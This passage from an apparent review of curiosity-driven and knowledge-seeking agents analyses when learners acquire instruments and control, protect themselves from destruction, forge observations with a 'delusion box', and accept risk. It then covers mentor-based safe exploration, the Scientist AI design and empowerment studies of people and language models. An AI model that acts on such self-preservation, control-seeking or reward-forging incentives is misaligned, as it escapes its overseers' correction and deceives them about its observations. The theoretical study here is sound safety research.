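A one-step learner never acquires the instruments while it has something to read, just as it never carried the coin to the scanner. Each morning it compares one bit from reading with zero from acquiring them, regardless of the size of the question or the deadline. A campaign learner with four days left and at least ten bits to learn compares four bits from reading with ten from acquiring the instruments.

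Sun and colleagues compared several learners in a simulated world with two clusters of five states, joined by a corridor of 50 states. Each had to learn how its actions moved it around. A planner that looked ahead went back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, especially early on. A reinforcement-learning program rewarded for its latest information gain got stuck in the first cluster, because it soon had nothing left to learn in the corridor. But a learner that considered only its next step also crossed repeatedly, probably because each step in the corridor was unfamiliar at first and so provided some immediate information. Short-sighted learners can therefore end up with more options without seeking them. The comparison comes from one typical run of 4,000 steps, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it measures the size of the advantage.

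Looking ahead exactly takes a lot of computation. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a 30-step plan has to cover more than 10¹⁸ possible histories. The planner in the experiment avoided this by holding the agent's beliefs fixed while it planned, then planning again after each observation. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as data accumulate, if the agent can get from any state to any other.

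This shortcut, planning with fixed beliefs, can exaggerate the value of instruments early in a campaign. The planner would count the same ten bits again on every future day, as if the 10-bit question could never be fully answered. It would therefore acquire the instruments even with a 30-day deadline, when they add nothing.

### Where new questions come from

A learner can keep finding things to learn because the world keeps changing. Suppose a lamp in another building switches on or off overnight with probability 0.1. An agent that knows the lamp's state today has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its state tomorrow. Checking it every day for a year yields about 172 bits, even though the lamp has only two states. In Barendregt and colleagues' foraging task, the more rewarding option can similarly switch after each decision. Their campaign learner gets credit for the uncertainty that feedback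 removes, but no penalty for the uncertainty that a switch adds.

When uncertainty can return, the drops in entropy no longer add up to the difference between the first belief and the last. Instead,

total gain = H(b₀) − E[H(b_T)] + uncertainty added along the way

Once the lamp can switch, an agent rewarded for each day's learning has a different incentive from one rewarded only for what it knows at the end. If they could choose how often the lamp switches, the first would make it switch with probability one half each day, so that every daily check provides a new bit, while the second would stop it from switching. Checking the first agent's lamp counts as learning here, even though its switching is pure noise, because the agent's question is about the lamp's present state and not about a fixed fact.

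The question may also be so broad that the agent never finishes answering it. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent whose goal is to explore its world entirely. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends the idea to worlds with randomness.

An agent can expect to learn at most the entropy of its prior about which possible world it is in, and that entropy can be small even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. If the agent gives the first world a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, it can expect to learn at most two bits. Other priors have infinite entropy, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) requires either a prior with finite entropy or discounting to keep the total value of information finite.

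Discounting does not always keep the total information gain finite. Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of slot machines, in which machine n has n possible outcomes and its first pull yields roughly log n of information. If new machines become available fast enough, the discounted total is infinite for every γ above zero. They conclude that the environment's total information content, or the speed at which it grows, must have a limit.

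Finally, the agent may create new unknowns. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has written about artificial curiosity since 1991, proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its model of the world. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) quotes his description of curiosity and boredom as "the explicit desire to improve the world model". A simple version of this learning progress is

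progress = error of the old model − error of the new model

with both errors measured on the same data. An agent that seeks progress leaves a familiar place once it gets boring. Like an information seeker, it also leaves a source of random numbers, because its predictions there never improve.

If such an agent has mastered every board game it owns, it can invent another and improve at predicting how play will go. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain no information this way, because it could deduce every consequence of the rules as soon as it wrote them down. A real learner can't do that, so it can still learn from a game it designed itself. The entropy ceiling doesn't limit this kind of progress, since it applies to a perfect reasoner with a fixed question.

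An agent that makes its own questions has reason to keep more options open than one that only answers them, because materials, tools and freedom of action all help it produce something new to learn about. Some designs build in the need for novelty by rewarding one module for surprising another. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) notes that the surprised module eventually adapts, so the first module loses that source of reward and has to find a new surprise.

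How far a learner would go in creating unknowns is still mostly argued about rather than tested. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes early experiments in small environments with a fixed number of states and actions. Agents rewarded for information gain did better than random search in these experiments, but they were exploring environments built by someone else, not creating unknowns of their own.

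### How effort shifts as an agent learns

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, simulated an agent that had both a fixed question and a renewable one. The renewable question was which of two goals held the reward. This was chosen at random on each trial, and a cue revealed it. The fixed question was where a gate in another direction led, which never changed. The agent could plan only three steps ahead, so on each trial it could investigate either the cue or the gate.

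The agent scored each plan by how desirable its expected outcomes were, plus its information gain multiplied by a weight w:

score = E[log p̃(O)] + w × information gain

Setting w to 1 gives expected free energy with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. Kouw's agent instead had to gain a certain amount of information, and the program raised w until the agent's plans met that requirement. No plan could meet it in this task, so w rose to its limit of 1,000 and information gain dominated the agent's choices.

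For the first 29 trials, the agent tried the gate every time and had to guess between the goals, choosing correctly 34% of the time. Its error about where the gate led fell from 0.83 to 0.18. From trial 30 on, it went to the cue every time and always reached the right goal. It was still somewhat uncertain about the gate, but the cue now offered more information, and kept doing so because the goal was chosen at random on each trial. An agent with w = 1 switched sooner, last trying the gate on trial 15.

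Two variations support this explanation. An agent that knew from the start where the gate led never tried it, while one whose beliefs about the gate were reset after each trial kept trying it indefinitely. By its own measure, the second agent learned something every time, although its knowledge never accumulated. In the formula for total gain, each reset adds back the uncertainty the agent had just removed, so the total can grow without limit.

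### What limits the incentive to gain control

Suppose an agent reads r bits a day, and k days of preparation would raise this to R. If its question has H bits and its deadline is T days away, preparing is strictly better exactly when

kR/(R − r) < T < H/r

The left side is the time the agent needs to make up for the days it spent preparing. The right side is the time it would need to finish without the instruments. With the rates used earlier, preparation helps on a 100-bit question if the deadline is four to 99 days away, and it never helps on a 3-bit question. A broader question therefore gives the agent reason to gain control over better equipment under a wider range of deadlines. A short deadline removes that reason, and so does a long one if the question is finite and the agent doesn't discount.

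Giving the agent a target also narrows the range. If it needs only six of the ten bits, it has reason to acquire the instruments only when its deadline is four or five days away. Kouw's required amount of information works the same way. When the agent's plans already meet the requirement, w is zero and the agent has no incentive to seek more. The requirement has to be achievable, though, because w rises to its maximum when no plan can meet it, as happened in the experiment with the gate.

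Memory loss makes the instruments worth acquiring over a wider range of deadlines. If the agent forgets everything overnight, it can never finish the 10-bit question at one bit a day, so it has reason to acquire the instruments whenever the deadline is at least four days away. This is true whether it is rewarded for what it learns each day or for what it knows at the end. On the last day it knows all ten bits if it has the instruments, rather than only one.

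## Whether a learner protects itself from destruction

A learner that loses its memory can start again, but destruction reduces its future learnability to zero, however much it had left to learn and however much time remained. An agent that maximizes future learning therefore has a reason to protect itself, even if nobody designed it to survive.

How strong that reason is depends on what the agent could still learn. Suppose an experiment x destroys the agent with probability d just after delivering its result. The rule for destructive experiments then weights later learning by the chance of survival. With T steps left, the agent should choose x over a harmless experiment y when

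I(x) + (1 − d) × E L_(T−1)(s_x, b_x) > I(y) + E L_(T−1)(s_y, b_y)

Suppose the agent has an endless question and each ordinary experiment yields one bit, while x yields ten bits but is available only now. With T steps left, the agent should choose x if the probability d that x destroys it is below 9/(T − 1). It therefore accepts a risk of up to 1% with 901 steps left and up to 10% with 91 steps left. With fewer than ten steps left, it accepts certain destruction.

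### Agents that can forge what they observe

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares how four idealized agents would treat their own survival. All four are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They differ only in what they value and how they weigh future steps.

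Ring and Orseau first gave each agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that runs any program the agent writes. The agent can use it to pass the world's output through unchanged or replace it with any other data.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it can gain from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | The maximum reward at every step |
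| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The prior probability of the environments it has ruled out | Nothing from constant use |

The first three agents use the box once they are confident enough that it exists. If the reinforcement-learning agent expects reward r without the box, it starts forging its reward by the time its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success to it. If it could forge success in two steps but would need ten to succeed without forging, a confidence of 1/256 is enough.

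The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with its history h. Suppose it thinks eight environments are equally likely, and all of them contain a delusion box. A forged observation rules out none of them, because the agent's own program determines what it sees in all eight. Observing the world can rule out seven of them, which reduces ρ(h) from 1 to 1/8. The box is an extreme case of the light that copies a lever. Using it occasionally could still be informative, for example to test whether it works.

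Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems. Their statement about the box concerns a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that knows the true environment when it plans but still scores its history by its original uncertainty. They expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly. The result also relies on the environment being deterministic. This agent seeks improbable observations, so a box that generated random static could trap it, as a noisy television would.

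### Surviving in order to learn

Ring and Orseau made the agents mortal by putting each agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box can give it the maximum reward at every step, so only a change to its code can lower its reward. One condition is that any such change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward.

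The knowledge-seeking agent also has to keep its code intact, because a replacement program would not choose informative actions. But Ring and Orseau argue that it has to do more than survive. They illustrate this with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. If its code were modified, this agent would see only predictable zeros, so it needs intact code to be surprised. But intact code does not guarantee a surprise, so the agent also has to look for one.

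Suppose a shelter is perfectly safe but contains nothing to learn, while each step outside provides one bit and then carries a 5% risk of destruction. The survival agent stays inside forever. A learner with an endless question and no deadline goes outside, where it learns 20 bits on average before it is destroyed.

An agent that is too cautious can fail to learn facts that affect its survival. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action erases the survival agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries the action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out.

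### When a learner accepts its own destruction

A learner loses the least from a fatal experiment by running it last. If the ten-bit experiment x remains available, the agent should run ordinary experiments for T − 1 steps and then run x. It learns T + 9 bits in total, whether x is harmless or certain to destroy it. The researcher who assays her rock at the last step does the same thing, except that a fatal x destroys the agent instead of the rock.

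A learner that saves a fatal experiment for its last step may never run it, though. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent always values what it will know a fixed number of steps from the present. At every step, it would plan to run the fatal experiment at the end of that period, then postpone it again as long as it could still learn from safe experiments.

These calculations credit the agent with a result that it does not survive to use. In the earlier comparison, an agent expected the same total reward whether it was rewarded after each experiment or for its knowledge at the end. This no longer holds if destruction erases the agent's memory. An agent rewarded only for what it knows at the deadline would refuse any experiment that was sure to destroy it, unless knowledge it had sent elsewhere also counted, as Cassini's data did for the scientists on Earth.

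The agent may also have no way to recognize a danger without trying it. Suppose a lever is equally likely to be harmless or fatal. The agent gains one bit if it survives a pull but observes nothing if the lever kills it, so the expected gain is 0.5 bits. If it could learn F bits from other experiments, pulling the lever first yields an average of 0.5 + 0.5F bits, and pulling it last yields F + 0.5. The agent should therefore answer its other questions before pulling the lever. With an endless supply of harmless questions and no deadline, it never has to pull the lever.

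This reasoning does not protect an agent that has not considered that the lever might be fatal. The agent treats the lever as another thing it knows little about, which gives it a reason to pull the lever early.

### How an idealized agent represents its own death

The 0.5 bits in the lever example depend on treating death as the absence of an observation. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death for AIXI this way in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output. If AIXI assigns 0.6 to seeing a light and 0.3 to seeing darkness, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as its estimated chance of dying at that step.

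They prove that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the sign of its other rewards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can expect any reward by living. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same agent seeks certain death, because zero is now the highest possible reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change the preferences of an agent without a deadline, but here the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards change.

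Expected information gain is never negative, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to prefer death. Ring and Orseau's utility −ρ(h), however, is always negative. This is harmless in their model, because an agent's history continues after something rewrites its code. But if death ended the history and counted as zero, their knowledge-seeking agent would prefer death to any amount of learning. Changing its utility to 1 − ρ(h) would fix this. A similar problem can arise if a designer subtracts a penalty for each step a learner takes. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the agent would prefer death once no experiment was expected to yield that much, unless it could avoid the penalty another way.

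In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability stands for death. They say they know of no strong arguments that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor model of a world that goes on.

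In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A perilous action gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. The values are the same if the missing half of the probability is treated as ignorance and expectations are calculated with a method for incomplete probabilities. But an agent that rescaled its probabilities to add up to one would value the perilous action at 2 and choose it. AIXI's apparent self-preservation therefore depends on a technical choice about how to treat missing probability.

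Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to other goals, including those of knowledge-seeking agents. A designer who accepts the death interpretation must then assign a utility to histories that end early. For a learner, the designer must decide whether knowledge has any value once the agent that gained it is destroyed.

Surviving also makes an agent believe it is in less danger. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that every step is safe and that every step has a 10% chance of killing it. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 26%, and after fifty steps, 0.5%. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but the agent's own experience can only lower the estimate, because the observation that would raise it is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as long as it survives,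 even in an environment that remains dangerous.

The estimate falls only for actions the agent takes. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never finds out whether jumping would kill it.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

In their paper on curiosity and asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a certain guarantee of success has to keep testing unlikely possibilities, even when the test could destroy it. One of them wondered about such a possibility as a child, when he asked himself whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

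The guarantee is called strong asymptotic optimality. Let V^π(h) be the average future reward, with later rewards discounted, of an agent that follows policy π after history h. Let V*(h) be the best value attainable from the same point, with both values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

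as the history grows longer. This sounds modest, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent stuck in a trap meets the standard if nothing it could do would help. But the guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, including very strange ones.

Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 50 times and decides never to try it again. Some computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt falls short of the best value in that environment, so the agent must try again. The same argument applies after each further attempt. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent must carry out every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

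The argument requires the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. An agent certain of near-maximal reward forever would have nothing to gain from exploring further, so it could stop without losing its guarantee.

Now take any event E. It remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which a particular course of action would cause E with a probability of at least ε. The agent takes that course of action infinitely often, so the probability that E has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

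(1 − ε)^n

which approaches zero. If ε is 1%, the figure is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can act freely in the real world will usually have some way to destroy itself. They say the label would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. For agents that approach the best value only on average over time, they prove a weaker result, that E either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

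The theorem covers reward-seeking agents with an optimality guarantee. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, maximize information gain only in bursts of exploration that serve their pursuit of reward. An agent that only maximizes information gain has no guarantee about reward in every computable environment, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such an agent can leave a suspicious lever alone as long as it has more to learn elsewhere. It may still choose a fatal experiment, but only after comparing what it would gain and lose.

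The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI either, because AIXI weighs exploration against the reward it would lose and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and a reward of 1 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that it never will, and trying it again is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent might be wrong, so it isn't guaranteed to be optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop.

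Much research on exploration avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can always return to an earlier state. Without that assumption, a designer needs something other than curiosity to keep the learner safe.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, who might be a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor's actions and their results, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the actions that maximize expected reward according to its current beliefs. Expected information gain therefore affects when the mentor takes over, but not which actions the mentor or Mentee chooses.

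Like BayesExp, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, if its discounting keeps its effective horizon bounded.

They tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others held traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq and a third agent with an optimality guarantee, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee also got more reward than its mentor, although it handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

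The design keeps Mentee from running dangerous experiments of its own, but it takes up the mentor's time and no longer guarantees that Mentee will eventually find the best policy. Mentee may never learn the results of an action that the mentor never tries.

The main objection is that exploration isn't the only source of danger. Cohen and colleagues say Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, because it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and enter a trap while pursuing reward. The experiment also assumed a mentor who already knew where every trap was. If the mentor can recognize dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the agent explore for itself while the mentor blocks those actions.

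### Exploring only where return is likely

Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee's situation with childhood. Parents try to give children surroundings in which mistakes are not permanent, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. An agent can apply a similar test to its own plans. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed an approach of this kind in 2012, in which the agent explores only where it can probably get back. A simple version allows an action a in state s only if

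P(the agent can return to s | a, b) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ. This adds a requirement to keep options open to an agent that otherwise seeks to learn. The agent may choose the most informative experiment that passes the test, even if another experiment would leave it with more options.

The limit on risk has to cover the whole campaign, not each trip separately. If every trip has a 99% chance of return and the risks are independent, the chance of returning from all 100 trips is only 37%.

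The rule excludes experiments that would probably strand or destroy the agent, but also useful one-way trips. At the fork with locking doors, the agent would go neither left nor right, so it would never read the note with the four-bit code. Cassini could not have made its final plunge. What else the rule forbids depends on what the state s includes. If s includes the condition of the rock, the researcher may never grind it, even on her last day, because she cannot restore it, but if s includes only her location, she may grind it at once. In both cases s must leave out her beliefs, or the rule would forbid any permanent learning.

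A more basic objection is that the agent has to estimate its chance of return before it goes. In unfamiliar territory it often doesn't know this chance, and a mistaken estimate can permit a fatal trip. Cohen and colleagues also list a related method, which allows only actions that probably lead to states similar to ones the agent has already observed. The agent then doesn't have to plan a way back, but it needs a good measure of similarity, because thin ice, for example, can look much like thick ice.

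### Prediction without a wish to learn more

A system that doesn't value future learning has no reason to protect itself in order to learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called the Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain a set of data, and another uses many theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training uses fixed data, with no feedback from the outside world, and changes only the system's internal parameters. The system keeps no memory between questions.

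This differs from Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which acts to make its own future observations predictable. Bengio and colleagues warn that a question-answering system could develop the same incentive if it maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since making the world more predictable could improve that accuracy. They propose never rewarding a prediction for what it causes. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, calls this property consequence invariance. LawZero is the organization where Bengio and others are developing the design.

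Removing the pursuit of outcomes also removes the pursuit of knowledge. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI averages their predictions and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. For example, if one theory gives a drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%, the system answers 50%. Unless someone added new data, it would give the same answer next year, whereas a campaign learner would try to run a trial. Fornasiere and colleagues intend this lack of drive as a safety feature, but it means someone else has to decide that the question is worth settling and then do the work.

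The system can still help people choose experiments, because its predictions supply the probabilities needed to calculate information gain. Bengio and colleagues recognize that an AI designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might still try to tamper with the sources of information. They suggest excluding tampering from any experiment and asking the system about a hypothetical world that its own computations do not affect. But if someone connected the system to a robot that automatically carried out the most informative series of experiments, the combination would again be a campaign learner, with reason to keep its instruments and itself intact.

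The main objection is that training might produce a system with hidden goals even if nobody rewards it for outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even when a safety filter checks its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

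R is defined by grouping randomly initialized predictors by their score on the training objective and taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

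Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither expectation is based on a measurement, and anyone who thinks goals can emerge as a by-product of learning to predict well will doubt that C is small. The bound also covers only the predictor, not agents that people build with it.

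## What people and trained agents do when learning and options diverge

Most of the agents discussed so far are idealized. Researchers have also studied whether people, language models and simulated agents act more like learners or like agents that keep their options open. Such a study has to measure the two aims separately and distinguish learning from novelty, because an agent can do something new without learning anything from it.

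### A game about combining elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed almost 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and try to make new elements by combining two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Players can reuse every element they create. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. The players received no reward, yet on average they made 158 attempts and ended up with 51 elements.

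Brändle and colleagues compared two explanations of how players choose. Under the first, which they call uncertainty-guided exploration, players favor elements they have seldom used. The value of an element e is

U(e) = √(log T / (t_e + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t_e is the number of times the player has chosen e. After 100 attempts, an unused element has a value of 2.15 and one used nine times has a value of 0.68.

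Under the second explanation, players seek empowerment, which here means the number of other elements that an element can help create. The element "human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of a pair is

E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

Players don't know the game's recipes in advance, so Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to approximate people's intuitions about what would combine with what. They then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen instead. Empowerment and uncertainty both helped predict the choices, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22 respectively.

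Part of the empowerment effect comes from a preference for pairs that work at all, since a failed combination creates nothing. Two further analyses accounted for this preference and used other versions of the empowerment measure. Their coefficients were 0.08 and 0.12.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the effect depends on knowing what the elements are. In *Tiny Alchemy*, 97 participants played a smaller version of the game with ordinary names and pictures. In *Tiny Pixels*, 98 participants played with the same recipes but scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Vode". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in *Tiny Alchemy* and −0.05 in *Tiny Pixels*, while the coefficient for uncertainty was 0.09 in both. The *Tiny Pixels* players may have wanted options just as much, but they could not tell which elements would provide them.

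These results separate options from novelty better than from learning. U(e) falls each time a player uses an element, whether or not the player learns anything. Suppose a player is sure that clay and life make a human. A one-step learner would try a different pair because it already knows this result, but a campaign learner would make the human because that single attempt would let it run dozens of new experiments. A preference for empowering elements could therefore come from a desire for options or from a desire to make discoveries later.

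The players' decisions to stop are equally ambiguous. Players were more likely to continue after creating empowering elements, but someone who wants to learn would also continue when there is more to discover. A clearer test would be whether players still favor "human" after finding all 83 elements it can help create. Its empowerment value is still 83 at that point, but there is little left to learn from it, so a player who still favored it would seem to value options for their own sake.

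### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five language models play *Little Alchemy 2*. Each model received the rules, its inventory and its past attempts, and made 500 attempts per game.

| Player | Average number of elements |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People, within 500 attempts | 42 |
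| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The comparison favors the models, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts. The two models that beat the human average, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how well empowerment and uncertainty predicted each model's choices. Most models relied mainly on uncertainty, and empowerment had almost no weight. For o1, both weights were higher than for people. The paper is unclear about DeepSeek-R1, describing both of its weights as "stronger/weaker".

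Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, led them to rely more on uncertainty but no more on empowerment. They tried more new pairs, most of which failed. Prompts that told GPT-4o to look ahead and avoid repetition did not significantly improve its results.

To find out why the weaker models neglected empowerment, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The model's choices and the uncertainty values were most visible in its first two layers, and the empowerment values were most visible in layer 72. Switching off the feature most closely tied to empowerment made the model rely on empowerment even less. Pan and colleagues conclude that such models decide too early, before processing empowerment. But layer 72 still comes before the model's output, and strengthening the feature did not help the model find more elements, so timing may not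 fully explain the neglect.

This study has the same main limitation as Brändle and colleagues' study, since the models also keep every element they create. Pan and colleagues also raised an element's empowerment value after each success and lowered it after each failure, so a model that returned to ingredients that had worked before could appear to seek empowerment. Some of the game's recipes may also have been in the models' training data, which would help them find elements without exploring.

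*ExplorationBench* (2026) avoids this last problem by testing models in invented worlds with unfamiliar rules. The leading systems could learn these rules by exploring, but not reliably. In one of the two worlds, systems told the rules scored 96–100%, better than any system that had to discover them. A system's rank in one world only weakly predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.35). *Look Before You Leap* (2026), whose tests included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, also found weaknesses in how language models explore. It reports that training them to explore improved their task performance.

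Unlike these benchmarks, which test learning, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures options. It estimates how much control agents based on models such as GPT-4o and o3 have over what they observe. Agents with more control generally earned more reward, and agents had much less control when they could not reason step by step. These results don't show whether agents seek control or gain it as a by-product of doing their tasks well.

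### Three measures in one open world

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) measured novelty, learning and control in the same players. They recorded 24 adults and 26 children playing *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft*, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal. They also trained agents with rewards for novelty, for visiting varied states, or for staying alive and unlocking achievements.

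Lidayan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the states each player visited, along with the player's information gain and empowerment. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no such relationship with success. Entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. They suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

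It would be easy to conclude that control helps people explore and learning does not, but the measures don't support this. The information-gain score depends on N, the number of times a player has taken an action in a particular state:

score = log(1 + N)

With base-2 logarithms, the first try of an action adds 1 to this score and the second adds 0.58, even if the action does nothing. The score therefore measures how novel the actions are. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that a player can score highly by trying many actions that have no effect.

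Their empowerment measure, in contrast, partly reflects learning. It uses only effects the player has already observed and treats the results of untried actions as unpredictable. Like the subjective empowerment discussed earlier, it can therefore rise when a player merely finds out what a tool does. The measure also adds up empowerment over all the states a player has visited, so it tends to be higher for players who have visited more of them.

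The trained agents provide some evidence that the aims overlap in this game. The agent trained to seek novelty reached about the same empowerment as the one trained on achievements, although neither was rewarded for empowerment. Both reached higher empowerment than the children, but only after far more practice.

In other environments, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, an agent curious about what it will observe can keep choosing an action with less reward because that action produces many distinct observations. The theorem is about learning and reward, not options.

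### What a restart does to the evidence

When a character in *Crafter* dies, the player starts again in a new random world with an empty inventory. The player loses tools, and with them many options, but keeps everything learned so far. A player who dies while experimenting therefore loses only the time it takes to rebuild. One player whose remarks Lidayan and colleagues transcribed says "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Taking this risk in the game is poor evidence that the same person would take it where death was permanent.

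Restarts can also make an agent look as if it values survival. Many curiosity-driven game agents receive a reward equal to their prediction error, the difference between what they predict and what they observe next. Suppose such an agent is in a new part of a game, where its error averages 1 per step. If it dies, it restarts in a familiar area and needs 50 steps to get back, with an average error of 0.1 per step. It therefore loses 0.9 in reward per step, or 45 in total, so staying alive increases its reward even though it receives none for survival itself.

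This reason disappears if the restart puts the agent in a new world that is just as hard to predict. It can also fail when the danger is unfamiliar. If a rare monster produces a total prediction error of 60 before killing the agent, the agent gains more from the encounter than the 45 it loses by dying. It then has reason to approach the monster until it can predict the encounter well. An agent that avoids death in one game may therefore seek it in another, without any change in what it values.

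The agents in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) avoid the noisy-television problem by predicting only those features of a scene that they can control or that can affect them. This mixes novelty with control, so one cannot tell from these agents whether novelty or control draws people or animals to explore. Burda and colleagues later compared ways to choose the features in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018).

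*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes several later approaches. One, random network distillation, trains the agent to predict the output of a fixed, random neural network and rewards it for its errors. The error falls as the agent sees similar scenes, so it works roughly like a count of visits. Another approach rewards disagreement among several models of the world, which copes better with noise but requires more computation. A third rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, which is closer to rewarding learning. These methods deal mainly with noise, and all of them still give little reward at a familiar starting point. An agent trained with any of them can therefore avoid death merely because dying sends it back there.

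### Simulations in which death is final

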